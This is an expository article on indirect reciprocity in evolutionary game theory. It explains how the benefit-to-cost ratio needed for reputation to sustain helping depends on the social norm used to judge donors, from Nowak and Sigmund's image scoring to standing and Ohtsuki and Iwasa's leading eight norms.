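# How much benefit must exceed cost for reputation to sustain helping, and why the answer depends on the social norm

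## The donation game, reputations and what a threshold measures

Indirect reciprocity can lead people to help strangers, because those who help earn a good reputation and third parties who know of it help them in turn. Researchers study it with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread or die out according to their payoffs. Helping has a cost, so a person who accepts help and never gives any seems bound to come out ahead. Much of the theory therefore concerns a threshold, the minimum ratio of benefit to cost at which a population of helpers can hold out against people who refuse to help. This threshold depends on the social norm by which people judge one another's acts, and theorists have been working it out for different norms since 1998.

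### A single encounter

Nearly all of this work uses one small model, the donation game. One person, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything. If b = 3 and c = 1, helping produces a combined gain of 2, but the donor loses 1 while the recipient gains 3.

If the two then swap roles and play once more, each has a choice to make, and the payoffs to one of them over both rounds are these:

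| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Refuse** | 3 | 0 |

Two helpers get 2 each and two refusers get nothing, yet a player gets more by refusing, whether the partner helps (3 instead of 2) or refuses (0 instead of −1). That makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a special one, as Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) point out in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. The gain from refusing is always c, whereas in the general prisoner's dilemma it can depend on what the partner does. Multiplying b and c by ten also leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged, which is why theorists can state their results as conditions on the single number b/c.

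Suppose a fraction x of a large population helps everyone and the rest help no one. People meet at random, and each has one chance to give help and one to receive it per round. A helper earns 3x − 1 on average and a refuser earns 3x. Taylor and Nowak (2007) explain in *Transforming the Dilemma* that payoffs determine how fast a strategy spreads, whether by offspring or by imitation. The helpers therefore dwindle, and the average payoff, 2x, falls to zero with them. Even with b = 300, refusers would still earn 1 more than helpers, because both have the same chance of meeting a helper. No ratio of benefit to cost is high enough to sustain helping until something ties the help a person receives to the help that person gives.

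### Help returned by someone else

Direct reciprocity can supply such a tie through repeated dealings between the same two people. In indirect reciprocity, the return comes from someone other than the person helped. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, summarises this as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours", and concedes that it sounds like a dubious promise, since a stranger has no obvious reason to settle somebody else's debt. The usual explanation is that strangers direct their help towards people with a record of helping, and have their own records to protect. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity needs only each person's memory of past partners, while indirect reciprocity needs a memory that the group shares.

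(People also pass help on out of gratitude: someone who has just received a favour does one for a third person. Sigmund notes that experiments have documented this well. It needs no reputations, and the thresholds below do not apply to it.)

Suppose Anna helps Ben at a cost of 1. Clara has never met Anna but hears about it, and later gives Anna a benefit of 3. If Anna had refused Ben, Clara would have refused Anna. Anna therefore ends up with −1 + 3 = 2 if she helps and 0 if she refuses. In this simple case, helping leaves her better off whenever the benefit b exceeds the cost c, so the critical ratio b/c is 1.

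But the arithmetic assumes that Clara hears about Anna's act, and hears about it correctly. It also assumes that she thinks better of Anna for it, which is less certain if Ben is known for refusing to help. And when Clara refuses to help someone with a bad reputation, onlookers will judge her refusal too.

### Judging and acting

Two separate rules are at work in Clara's behaviour. An assessment rule determines whether a donor counts as good or bad after an act. An action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the reputations involved. A social norm, in the usage of Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, is the two together. (The vocabulary is not settled. Peña and colleagues call the pair a "moral system" and keep "social norm" for the assessment rule alone.)

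The most important action rule is the discriminator's, which is to help good recipients and refuse bad ones. The simplest competing rules are to help everybody and to refuse everybody. A rule can also depend on the donor's own reputation. For example, a donor with a bad reputation might help even a bad recipient in order to repair that reputation. Since the donor and the recipient can each have one of two reputations, there are four possible situations. An action rule specifies whether to help in each one, so there are 16 possible rules.

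Theorists classify assessment rules by how much an observer must know to apply them. Under a first-order rule, the observer considers only whether the donor helped. Under a second-order rule, the observer also considers the recipient's reputation, so refusing to help a bad recipient can be judged differently from refusing to help a good one. A third-order rule adds the donor's previous reputation. Staying is a third-order rule because the donor's reputation doesn't change when the recipient is bad, so a good donor who refuses to help remains good and a bad donor who does the same remains bad.

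Each extra piece of information squares the number of possible assessment rules. There are 4 first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules. Pairing the 256 with the 16 action rules gives 4,096 norms, most of which Sigmund calls nonsensical. When both parties act at once, an observer can also use the partner's action, and Peña and colleagues searched all 1,048,576 resulting combinations. Assessment may also involve chance. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), the rule gives a probability of being judged good, so observers may, for example, overlook one refusal in five.

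Four second-order norms come up again and again. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024), in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, treat them as the standard set. The entries give the donor's reputation after the act:

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | good | bad | bad |
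| Simple Standing | good | good | bad | good |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Scoring is a first-order rule, since the reputation it assigns never depends on the recipient, but it fits in the same table. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named Stern Judging in *Stern-Judging*, where they saw it emerge in a model with selection on groups as well as individuals.

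Under all four norms, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. The norms differ only over bad recipients. Helping a bad recipient can count as good or bad, and so can refusing one, which makes four combinations. The table includes all four.

A discriminator's payoff depends on how the norm judges donors who meet a bad recipient. Clara, a discriminator, refuses to help Dan because he has a bad name. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging she remains good, and her next donor will help her. Under Scoring and Shunning she becomes bad, and at her next turn as recipient a discriminator will withhold the 3 she would otherwise have received. Helping Dan would have cost her 1 and kept her name good under Scoring, but not under Shunning.

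### Agreement, ignorance and error

The table doesn't specify whose opinion counts. The simplest assumption is that reputations are public, meaning that everybody agrees on who is good and who is bad. This could happen if a single observer judged each encounter and the verdict reached the whole population by gossip, or if an institution published ratings. Under private assessment, each observer forms an opinion independently, and donors act on their own opinion of the recipient. Suppose Anna helps Ben, whom she considers good but Clara considers bad. If both women follow Stern Judging, Clara sees Anna helping a bad man and judges her to be bad, although Anna did what the norm asks of her. Kawakatsu and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which members of a group agree among themselves but not with outsiders.

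A donor may not know the recipient's reputation, which is different from disagreeing with others about it. The probability that a donor knows the reputation is q, and a common assumption is that a discriminator gives strangers the benefit of the doubt and helps them. Sigmund distinguishes this from the case in which Anna knows Ben but missed his latest act, so she keeps her old opinion of him.

Then there are mistakes, of which the models use three kinds:

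- With probability μ an observer reverses a judgement and records as bad a donor whom the norm calls good, or the other way round.
- With probability μe intended help fails. The donor meant to help but lacked the money or the time, and onlookers see a refusal.
- With probability ε an observer mistakes a refusal for help. Glynatsi and colleagues give a reason to expect this one: people who refuse have an incentive to disguise it.

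Papers define action errors differently. Glynatsi and colleagues, like Peña and colleagues, assume that intended help can fail but an intended refusal always succeeds. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) allows both kinds of error, so a donor who means to refuse sometimes helps by accident. Two thresholds computed "with 2% action errors" may therefore not be comparable.

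The model has to include this noise from the start, because errors can change the answer completely. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (Perret, Krellner and Han, 2021) found numerous stable norms under private assessment when nobody makes mistakes, and none when people do.

### Persisting, invading and the amount of help

A critical ratio is a value of b/c above which a particular result holds, but the result differs between papers. Most often it is evolutionary stability. A norm is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone follows it, its followers earn strictly more than any rare deviant.

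The word "strictly" rules out ties, which occur when discriminators never err. Everyone in such a population is good, so everyone helps everyone, and a person who helps unconditionally behaves and earns exactly the same as a discriminator. Unconditional helpers can then become more common by drift, until there are too few discriminators left to keep refusers out. The two strategies behave differently only when there is an occasional bad recipient, and in an established population of discriminators the bad recipients come from errors.

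"Any rare deviant" also needs qualifying. When reputations are public, a deviant can change their own actions but not how the community judges, so Glynatsi and colleagues test each norm only against the 15 other action rules. Sigmund warns that resistance to other action rules does not imply resistance to other assessment rules. When he mixes fully informed followers of Simple Standing and Stern Judging, neither group gains on the other, although each norm on its own is stable in the usual sense. Some thresholds concern only a single rival, usually someone who always refuses to help.

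Stability is about whether helping persists once it is common. Whether it can get started is a separate matter, and Taylor and Nowak provide a compact model in which the two come apart. Discriminators meet people who always refuse, and a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q. Discriminators always help one another, and they help a refuser only when they do not recognise one. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/2, the average payoffs, counting one turn in each role, are:

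| | Meets a discriminator | Meets a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Refuser** | 1.5 | 0 |

A lone refuser among discriminators earns 1.5 while they earn 2, so helping persists. This holds whenever b − c > b/2, which means b/c > 2. For other values of q, the critical ratio is 1/q, the threshold first derived in 1998. However, a lone discriminator among refusers earns −0.5 while they earn 0, so universal refusal is also stable. Increasing b doesn't change this, because no one helps the lone discriminator.

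A break-even point lies between these extremes. For q = 1/2, discriminators out-earn refusers once their share of the population exceeds 1/(b/c − 1). This break-even share is one half when b/c is 3, one third when it is 4 and one ninth when it is 10. It keeps shrinking as b/c rises but never reaches zero.

In a finite population, a few discriminators can pass that point by luck, so theorists sometimes use a weaker test. If selection is weak and the population is large, a single discriminator is more likely to take over than a neutral strategy, one with no advantage or disadvantage, provided that discriminators earn more than refusers when they make up one third of the population. Here that requires b/c > 4. The same game with the same value of q therefore has a critical ratio of 2 for discriminators to persist and 4 for a single discriminator to have a better chance of taking over than a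 neutral strategy. No finite ratio lets discriminators invade a very large population in which luck plays no part.

The amount of helping that results is a third matter, and b/c does not affect it. Kawakatsu and colleagues note that the amount of help in a population of only discriminators does not depend on b or c. Peña and colleagues find the same for every norm they examine, so they score stability and cooperation separately. Once everybody follows a given norm, their reputations and acts depend on its rules and on the error rates, neither of which involves payoffs.

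We can calculate the size of the effect for the four norms in the table by assuming that reputations are public and known to all, everyone is a discriminator, and observers reverse 2% of judgements. Under Stern Judging or Simple Standing, a discriminator always does what the norm approves of, so only a reversed judgement can give anyone a bad reputation. In the long run, 98% of people have good reputations, so donors help in 98% of encounters.

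Under Scoring, whoever meets a bad recipient refuses to help and normally becomes bad. If h is the share of good people, in the long run h must equal 0.98h + 0.02(1 − h), which gives h = 1/2. Shunning gives the same equation because it also treats refusing a bad recipient as bad. Half of all encounters then end in refusal. Reducing errors to one reversal in a million leaves the long-run share at one half, though the population takes longer to reach it. If intended help also fails 2% of the time, the share of good people stays at about 96% under Stern Judging but falls to about 34% under Scoring.

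A high benefit can therefore make refusing a losing strategy without making help more frequent among those who already follow the norm. Conversely, a norm that yields 98% help when everyone follows it may still collapse if b/c is so low that a deviant earns more.

Anna came out ahead because she paid 1 to help Ben and got 3 back from Clara, but b > c is not enough to sustain helping under every norm that rewards helping the good. When errors are very rare, the leading eight, a set of norms that Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified in the 2000s, are stable whenever b exceeds c. Glynatsi and colleagues list sixteen other norms, also with public reputations and nearly everyone helping, that are stable only if b exceeds 2c. At b = 1.5 and c = 1, the leading eight are stable and those sixteen are not, although helping has the same cost and benefit under all of them. Taylor and Nowak's threshold of 1/q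 does not explain the difference, since it comes from how often donors recognise a refuser, and their model assumes that a discriminator who turns a refuser away keeps a good name. What feature of a norm, then, determines whether b > c is enough?

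## Image scoring and the first threshold, 1998

Scoring is the simplest of the four norms and the first for which anyone derived a critical ratio. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) began with a computer simulation in which people keep count of one another's helpful acts, then simplified it until they could solve it exactly. They found the condition b/c > 1/q. Scoring's penalty for refusing to help a bad recipient affects how many discriminators a population needs, but it does not enter this formula.

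### Counting helpful acts

In the simulation, everybody starts with an image score of 0. A donor who helps gains a point and a donor who refuses loses one, whoever the recipient is. Scores stay between −5 and +5. Each person also has a fixed number k and helps only recipients whose score is at least k. With k = 0, a person helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. With k = −5, a person helps everybody, because no score is lower, and with k = +6, a person helps nobody. Theorists use "defector" for someone who never helps and "discriminator" for someone who refuses only some of the time. Nowak and Sigmund count every strategy with k of 0 or less as cooperative, because its followers help people who have not yet had a chance to act.

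Their first population had 100 members, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, a high benefit-to-cost ratio of 10. Each generation had 125 encounters between a random donor and a random recipient, so each person took part in 2.5 on average. People then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited k but not the score. The population started with a random mix of strategies, and k = −4, −1 and 0 dominated within 20 generations. By generation 166 everyone had k = 0, the most demanding of the cooperative strategies.

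Two people hardly ever met twice, so direct reciprocity cannot explain the helping. Very little punishment was enough to sustain it. Someone with exactly two encounters in a lifetime loses by refusing only if they are the donor in the first and the recipient in the second, which happens a quarter of the time. Among people with k = 0, a defector therefore loses b/4 on average. The defector also saves c on average, because two encounters include an average of one turn as donor. At b/c = 10 the loss is two and a half times the saving, and defecting would be the better choice only at ratios below 4.

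In a longer run, Nowak and Sigmund let one child in a thousand take a random strategy instead of its parent's, and raised the number of encounters to 300 per generation. The population never settled over ten million generations. Discriminators with k = 0 or −1 would last for a long time, while people with k = −4 or −5, who help practically everyone, slowly became more common among them. Defectors then exploited these helpers and took over, until discriminators displaced them and the cycle began again. When Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional helpers from the possible strategies, cooperative populations lasted much longer.

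Other simulations also let donors consult their own score. Some donors helped only if the recipient's score was high enough and their own was still low, on the reasoning that a person with a good name need not improve it. Others helped if either condition held. Between 55% and 80% of encounters ended in help in these runs, but fewer than 0.1% did when donors looked only at their own score. If nobody looks at the recipient's score, a good score brings no extra help, so donors have no reason to earn one by helping.

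### When only some people are watching

In the model so far, everyone knew every score. In the next version, about ten randomly chosen people witnessed each encounter, and only they and the recipient updated their score for the donor. Anyone without information about a person assumed a score of 0. Different people could therefore hold different scores for the same donor, which makes this an early model of private assessment.

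Nowak and Sigmund ran the model for three population sizes, keeping b/c at 10 and the average number of encounters at 20 per person. Averaged over the generations, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Cooperation fell because ten witnesses are half of the smallest population but only a tenth of the largest.

Those fractions are not values of q, because a person who missed one act may well have seen an earlier one by the same donor. Later work had to determine how a missed observation affects an opinion. Population size also changes the strength of random drift, and Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, warn that drift can strongly affect evolution in simulations of 50 to 100 individuals. The three runs therefore don't separate the effect of fewer witnesses from the effect of weaker drift.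 Still, lack of information is the natural explanation, and the exact calculation supports it.

When few others witnessed each act, donors also benefited from building a better reputation than they needed. Among donors who stopped helping once their own score was high enough, the most common stopping point was a score of 1 with full information. It rose to 4 with partial information, because others did not see everything a donor did.

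### A formula from two scores

Exact calculation is difficult with integer scores, so Nowak and Sigmund used only two scores for it, good and bad. Everyone starts with a good score, and under the Scoring rule defined above, each person's latest act as donor sets their score. In each round, people pair off at random, and chance decides which of the two is the donor. As before, the donor knows the recipient's score with probability q, and discriminators help when they don't know the score.

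(Trusting strangers is partly a result and not just a convenience. The two researchers first let discriminators help in the opening round, when nobody has a record, with any probability p. They found that once discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, the more trusting ones spread at the expense of the less trusting. Helping early earns a good name, and they liken this first help to "an entrance fee to the club".)

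Now suppose that nearly everyone is a discriminator. Nobody makes mistakes in this model, so the discriminators all have good scores and always help one another. A defector among them saves c at each turn as donor. The first refusal makes the defector bad for life, and from then on a donor who recognises the defector will refuse to help. That happens with probability q. Turns as donor and as recipient are equally frequent, so an exposed defector gives up qb on average for every c saved. Defecting is a losing strategy if qb > c, which is to say

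b/c > 1/q.

This calculation ignores the time before exposure, when the defector has not yet been a donor and still looks good. If lives are long, that hardly matters. Nowak and Sigmund therefore let each round be followed by another with a fixed probability w, which makes the expected number of rounds n = 1/(1 − w). The chance that a defector has not yet been a donor halves with every round. Adding up over a lifetime, a defector has a good score in 2n/(n + 1) rounds on average, and a bad one in the remaining fraction (n − 1)/(n + 1) of all rounds. Donors can refuse a known defector only in those remaining rounds, so the average loss per turn as recipient shrinks to qb(n − 1)/(n + 1). Discriminators resist defectors if this exceeds c:

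b/c > (n + 1)/(q(n − 1)).

In the papers the same condition appears as a minimum number of rounds, n > (bq + c)/(bq − c).

With q = 0.5 and n = 5, a defector looks good for 10/6, or about 1.7, of the five rounds and is exposed for the other two thirds. Half of the donors recognise an exposed defector, so the defector misses out on b in one third of its turns as recipient. This average loss, b/3, exceeds c only if b/c is above 3. The simple formula 1/q gives a threshold of 2.

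The critical ratio for some other values:

| Expected rounds n | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12 |
| no limit | 1 | 2 | 10 |

For any finite number of rounds n, b/c must exceed 1/q by a margin that depends on when players give and receive help. If everyone gives once and receives once in every round, all defectors are exposed after the first round, and the factor (n + 1)/(n − 1) becomes n/(n − 1). With five rounds and full information, this lowers the critical ratio from 1.5 to 1.25. When b/c is 10 and everyone knows every score, as in the first simulation, the two-score formula requires only about 1.2 rounds.

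### How many discriminators it takes

All this assumes that discriminators are already in the great majority. If they make up only a fraction x of the population and the rest are defectors, a bad score costs a defector less, because only discriminators had any help to withhold. The loss is multiplied by x, and the break-even share of discriminators becomes

x = (c/b)(n + 1)/(q(n − 1)).

The required share of discriminators is the critical ratio divided by the actual b/c. With q = 0.5 and n = 5 the critical ratio is 3, so at b/c = 6 discriminators spread if they make up more than half the population and lose ground to defectors if they make up less. At b/c = 3 the required share is 100%, which means discriminators can no longer resist defectors.

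Taylor and Nowak's model in the previous section also has a break-even share, and for many rounds it has the same critical ratio, 1/q. But there refusing a defector costs no reputation, whereas under Scoring the discriminator stays bad until the next act of help. For q = 0.5 the two assumptions give these break-even shares:

| b/c | Scoring, 5 rounds | Scoring, no limit on rounds | Refusing a defector costs no reputation |
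|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| 6 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 30% | 20% | 11% |

The critical ratio doesn't reflect the penalty for justified refusal because it applies to a population where defectors are rare, so discriminators almost never have to refuse anyone. When defectors are common, discriminators lose their good reputations by refusing to help them, and more discriminators are needed to resist the defectors.

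### Why unconditional helpers creep in

Nowak and Sigmund then added unconditional helpers, who help everyone. Because these helpers never punish defectors, the outcome still depends on the share of discriminators, and the break-even value stays the same. If the share of discriminators exceeds that value, defectors die out. The remaining discriminators and unconditional helpers then do equally well, so their shares change only by drift.

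Drift may take a while to bring the discriminators below the break-even share. In the long simulation, b/c was 10, everyone knew every score, and people had six encounters on average. The two-score formula gives a break-even share of 14% for these conditions, so discriminators could become a small minority before the population was in danger. The population still ended up in danger repeatedly.

Unconditional helpers don't merely tie, however. As long as some defectors remain, they can do better than discriminators. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, that everyone knows every score, and that people give once and receive once in each of five rounds on average. If 60% of the population are discriminators, 20% help unconditionally and 20% defect, the formulas in *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* give these average lifetime payoffs:

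| Strategy | Lifetime payoff |
|---|---|
| Unconditional helper | 7.0 |
| Discriminator | 6.3 |
| Defector | 4.8 |

Discriminators beat defectors. But with this many discriminators, a good score is worth more than the cost of helping, and anyone who refuses to help a defector gives up that score. The process that removes defectors therefore also shifts the balance from discriminators towards unconditional helpers. Lecture slides from the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru (ICTS, 2025) still introduce indirect reciprocity with the 1998 simulation, then immediately raise the objection that donors may prefer to help even a bad recipient for the sake of their own reputation.

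The result changes if every player lives for the same number of rounds. With exactly two rounds, refusing to help in the second does not hurt a player, because no one will use their reputation afterward. Discriminators therefore save c on each defector they turn away and earn more than unconditional helpers. Nowak and Sigmund found that at b/c = 10, a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers repels defectors at once if more than 20% are discriminators, and defectors take over if fewer than about 11% are. Between those values, defectors spread at first, but discriminators then gain on the unconditional helpers and drive the defectors out, leaving more discriminators than before.

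Frequent attacks by defectors therefore keep a population resistant by raising the share of discriminators. Defectors win only if they appear so rarely that this share can drift from 20% down to 11% without interruption. The result is fragile, because when the number of rounds varies at random, as in the derivation of the critical ratio, the gap between the two percentages closes and a single break-even share remains.

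The exact tie between discriminators and unconditional helpers is not robust either. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund point out that if people sometimes fail to help because they lack the means, selection rather than drift determines the mixture of the two, though defectors may still be able to invade it.

### Acquaintance in place of kinship

Nowak and Sigmund saw that their condition for indirect reciprocity, q > c/b, has the same form as Hamilton's rule. William Hamilton showed in the 1960s that natural selection can favour helping a relative if r > c/b, where r is the coefficient of relatedness, the probability that the two share a given gene by descent. Since r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins, the benefit must be more than twice the cost for a sibling and more than eight times the cost for a cousin. When donors recognise half of the people they meet, indirect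 reciprocity requires the same ratio of benefit to cost as helping a sibling.

The thresholds for kin selection and reputation have the same form, but crossing them has different effects. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives payoff tables for both cases. When b/c exceeds 1/r, helpers of kin earn more than defectors in any mixture of the two, so they can spread from very small numbers. When b/c exceeds 1/q, discriminators earn more than defectors only if there are already enough discriminators.

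*Five Rules* also gave the threshold its familiar form. Nowak set out five ways in which cooperation can evolve and reduced each to a critical value of b/c:

| Mechanism | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|
| Kin selection | 1/r |
| Direct reciprocity | 1 divided by the probability that the same two people meet again |
| Indirect reciprocity | 1/q |
| Networks, where people interact only with neighbours | the number of neighbours per person |
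| Group selection | 1 plus the maximum group size divided by the number of groups |

Under indirect reciprocity, with the payoffs that Taylor and Nowak also use, discriminators resist defectors if b − c > b(1 − q), or b/c > 1/q. Up to a common factor, the payoffs match those of direct reciprocity with q replacing the probability of meeting again, so all the thresholds are the same with that substitution.

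The short derivation leaves out most of the 1998 model. It has no rounds, so a defector gets no grace period, and it has no penalty for refusing to help defectors, so the norm is no longer really Scoring. Nowak acknowledged that the condition is only a necessary one, obtained by comparing just two strategies, and that nobody had yet exactly analyzed the realistic case in which scores are gradual and people hold different opinions of the same person.

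Textbooks tend to lose such qualifications. The 1998 wording was that cooperation "can only be stable if" q exceeds c/b. In *How Populations Cohere*, a chapter of the textbook *Theoretical Ecology* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2007), cooperation "can evolve provided" that q exceeds c/b, which a student could easily take for a guarantee.

In the 1998 calculation, a rare defector earns less than the others if b/c is above the critical ratio, provided that the population is large and free of errors and that nearly everyone is a discriminator and lives long enough. This result applies only to defectors. Unconditional helpers earn the same as discriminators whatever the values of b, c and q, so no ratio of benefit to cost makes error-free discriminators evolutionarily stable under Scoring.

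## Justified refusal and the leading eight norms, 2001 to 2006

Under Scoring, a discriminator would do better to help everyone. Clara is among discriminators who know every reputation, with b = 3 and c = 1. If she refuses to help Dan, who has a bad reputation, she saves 1 but loses an average of 3 before she can restore her own.

The same arithmetic deters Clara from refusing a good recipient, which is how Scoring keeps defectors out. But Scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so every refusal saves c and forfeits b. Clara therefore does best to help everybody if b exceeds c and nobody if b is below c. No ratio of b to c makes it best to help only good recipients. This did limited harm in the error-free model of 1998, but once people make mistakes, even established discriminators regularly meet bad recipients.

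### What errors do to Scoring

Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected in *Evolution of Cooperation through Indirect Reciprocity* (2001) that a selfish donor should look after their own score and has nothing to gain from checking the recipient's. In their simulations of a population of many groups that exchange migrants, a strategy that excuses justified refusals usually did better than image scoring.

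*A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) then showed that errors rule out indirect reciprocity based on image scoring. In its model, intended help sometimes fails and, as in the 1998 derivation, each round leads to another with a fixed probability. Discriminators and unconditional helpers can coexist for a while, but defectors can invade the mixture.

*Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) gives the shortest explanation of why discriminators never earn the highest payoff under scoring. A discriminator acts as a defector would when they recognise a bad recipient, and as an unconditional helper would in every other encounter. Because scores depend only on the act, each choice also affects the discriminator's reputation as it would a defector's or a helper's. A discriminator's payoff is therefore a weighted average of the other two payoffs,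 so it cannot exceed both.

The ranking depends on z, the share of discriminators in the population. If lives are long, helping everybody beats helping nobody when

z > c/(bq(1 − μe)),

where q is the probability of knowing a recipient's reputation and μe the probability that intended help fails. Above this share, unconditional helpers earn most, discriminators come second and defectors last. Below it the order is reversed, and exactly at it all three tie.

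If the share of discriminators starts above the threshold, defectors die out. Unconditional helpers meanwhile gain on discriminators until the share of discriminators falls to the threshold, where any small chance decrease lets defectors take over. With full information and 2% of intended help failing, the threshold is 34% at b/c = 3 and 10% at b/c = 10. A higher ratio lowers the threshold, but selection still brings the share of discriminators down to it, so no value of b/c makes the mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers stable.

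### Good standing

The obvious fix is to stop blaming people for refusing to help those who deserve to be refused. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed this idea, which he called standing, in 1986, and it is the basis of the norm Simple Standing.

Sigmund points out that standing had already solved a similar problem in direct reciprocity. If two people each copy the other's last move, one failed attempt to help sets off a chain of retaliation. A contrite variant of this strategy uses standing to stop the chain. Nowak and Sigmund wrote in 1998 that Sugden's strategy was probably "a good approximation to how indirect reciprocation actually works", although they analysed the simpler rule.

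In the model of Panchanathan and Boyd, with the same errors that ruin Scoring, standing is evolutionarily stable.

Allowing for justified refusal requires more information, however. To judge Clara's refusal to help Dan, an observer has to know that Dan is bad. Dan may be bad because he refused Eva, but that depends on whether Eva was good, which depends on how she had treated somebody else. Gossip can shorten this chain by telling observers who is good or bad, but Brandt and Sigmund warn that it also makes misperception and manipulation more likely. They leave open whether people can manage such judgements. They add that Scoring could still describe human behaviour even though it penalises those who refuse to help bad people, since people in many experiments punish others at their own expense.

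### Attempts to rescue Scoring

One defence is to look for a stable mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers, rather than a population made up only of discriminators. In 2003, Michael Fishman found such a mixture, which repels defectors despite errors as long as everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds. The outcome thus seemed to depend on whether a model used fixed lifetimes, as Fishman's did, or random ones, as Panchanathan and Boyd's did.

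Brandt and Sigmund considered both assumptions unrealistic. In an experiment all players can start together, but in a natural population people join one at a time and interact with others of every age. There, the weighted-average argument applies to any distribution of lifetimes, including fixed ones, and defectors win. Defectors also win if discriminators distrust strangers, if the strategies differ in their error rates, or if discriminators with a bad reputation help everyone in order to restore it.

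Brandt and Sigmund then broke the tie by letting each person's circle of acquaintances grow with age. They took the idea from Mojdeh Mohtashemi and Lik Mui, in whose model a recipient gains the donor's acquaintances along with the help. A young discriminator knows few reputations and so seldom refuses anyone, while an older one refuses more often. Each person's reputation reflects their previous turn, when they knew slightly fewer people's reputations. At any moment, discriminators are therefore refusing more often than their reputations show, which gives them an advantage.

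Let q now be the average chance of knowing a reputation, and s the same average for what people knew one round earlier. Provided that few people live for only one round, a stable mixture exists if

b/c > 1/(s(1 − μe)).

Take b/c = 3, q = 0.8, s = 0.7 and 2% of intended help failing. The critical ratio is about 1.46, and the mixture settles at 49% discriminators. Defectors can spread only if that share falls below about 43%, so there is now a margin of safety where before there was none. The margin disappears if knowledge stops growing with age. (The opposite assumption works too: knowledge can shrink with age if discriminators refuse strangers. Brandt and Sigmund observe that in both cases people should become more tight-fisted as they grow old.)

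The other defence keeps a first-order rule but has observers consider more than one of the recipient's past acts. Berger (2011), in *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity*, argued that theorists had concluded too quickly that observers need to know other people's earlier reputations. He proposed tolerant scoring, which forgives a single refusal. According to Sigmund, observers need to sample only two of the recipient's past acts to use it.

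Suppose a tolerant donor samples two acts from a recipient's long record and refuses only if both were refusals. A recipient who refuses in a fraction p of their turns will then be refused with probability p². Refusing 5% of the time leads to rejection once in 400 encounters, and refusing half the time leads to rejection once in four. The first few refusals barely raise the risk of rejection, but further ones raise it more. Under Scoring, every refusal raises the risk by the same amount, so the best strategy is either never to refuse or always to refuse.

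If 5% of intended help fails, tolerant discriminators end up refusing in about 5.3% of their turns. Under Scoring, the same failures would multiply until nobody helped. Tolerant discriminators earn more than a rare defector whenever b exceeds c, and more than a rare unconditional helper if b/c is below about 10. Above that limit, they lose more from occasional rejections than they save from their few refusals.

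These limits apply only to those two rivals. A stricter donor, who refuses anyone with at least one refusal in the two sampled acts, would earn more than the tolerant discriminators if b/c were below about 5. The b/c ratios at which tolerant discriminators can hold their own therefore depend on which rivals the model includes.

Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, extended the argument from tolerant scoring to image scoring in general. If donors observe several past acts, cooperation can be stable even at substantial error rates. They defended first-order information again in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information* (2016). The failure that Panchanathan and Boyd identified therefore comes from using a two-valued score, which a single act can reverse. An observer who does not know whether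 a refusal was justified can partly compensate by looking at a longer record.

### A search through 4,096 norms

Simple Standing was one norm that worked, but nobody knew how many others did. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found out in 2004 by testing every norm of a given complexity. *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006) explains what the successful norms have in common.

Their population is large, its members meet in random pairs, play once and change partners, and reputations are public. The search covered all 4,096 pairings of a third-order assessment rule with an action rule. Each assessment rule has to cover eight cases, since a good or bad donor can help or refuse a good or bad recipient. (Many of the 4,096 are the same norm in disguise. Exchanging the words "good" and "bad" throughout changes nothing of substance, which leaves 2,080 distinct norms.)

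A norm had to pass two tests, both of which assumed that errors were rare but did occur. First, nearly all encounters had to end in cooperation when everybody followed the norm, which excludes norms under which everyone stably refuses to help. Second, the norm had to be evolutionarily stable against the 15 other action rules, which excludes unconditional helping because defectors can invade it.

Eight norms passed. Ohtsuki and Iwasa describe what they share in four principles:

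- Maintenance of cooperation: a good donor helps a good recipient and stays good.
- Identification of defectors: anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Justified punishment: a good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good.
- Apology and forgiveness: a bad donor helps a good recipient and becomes good again.

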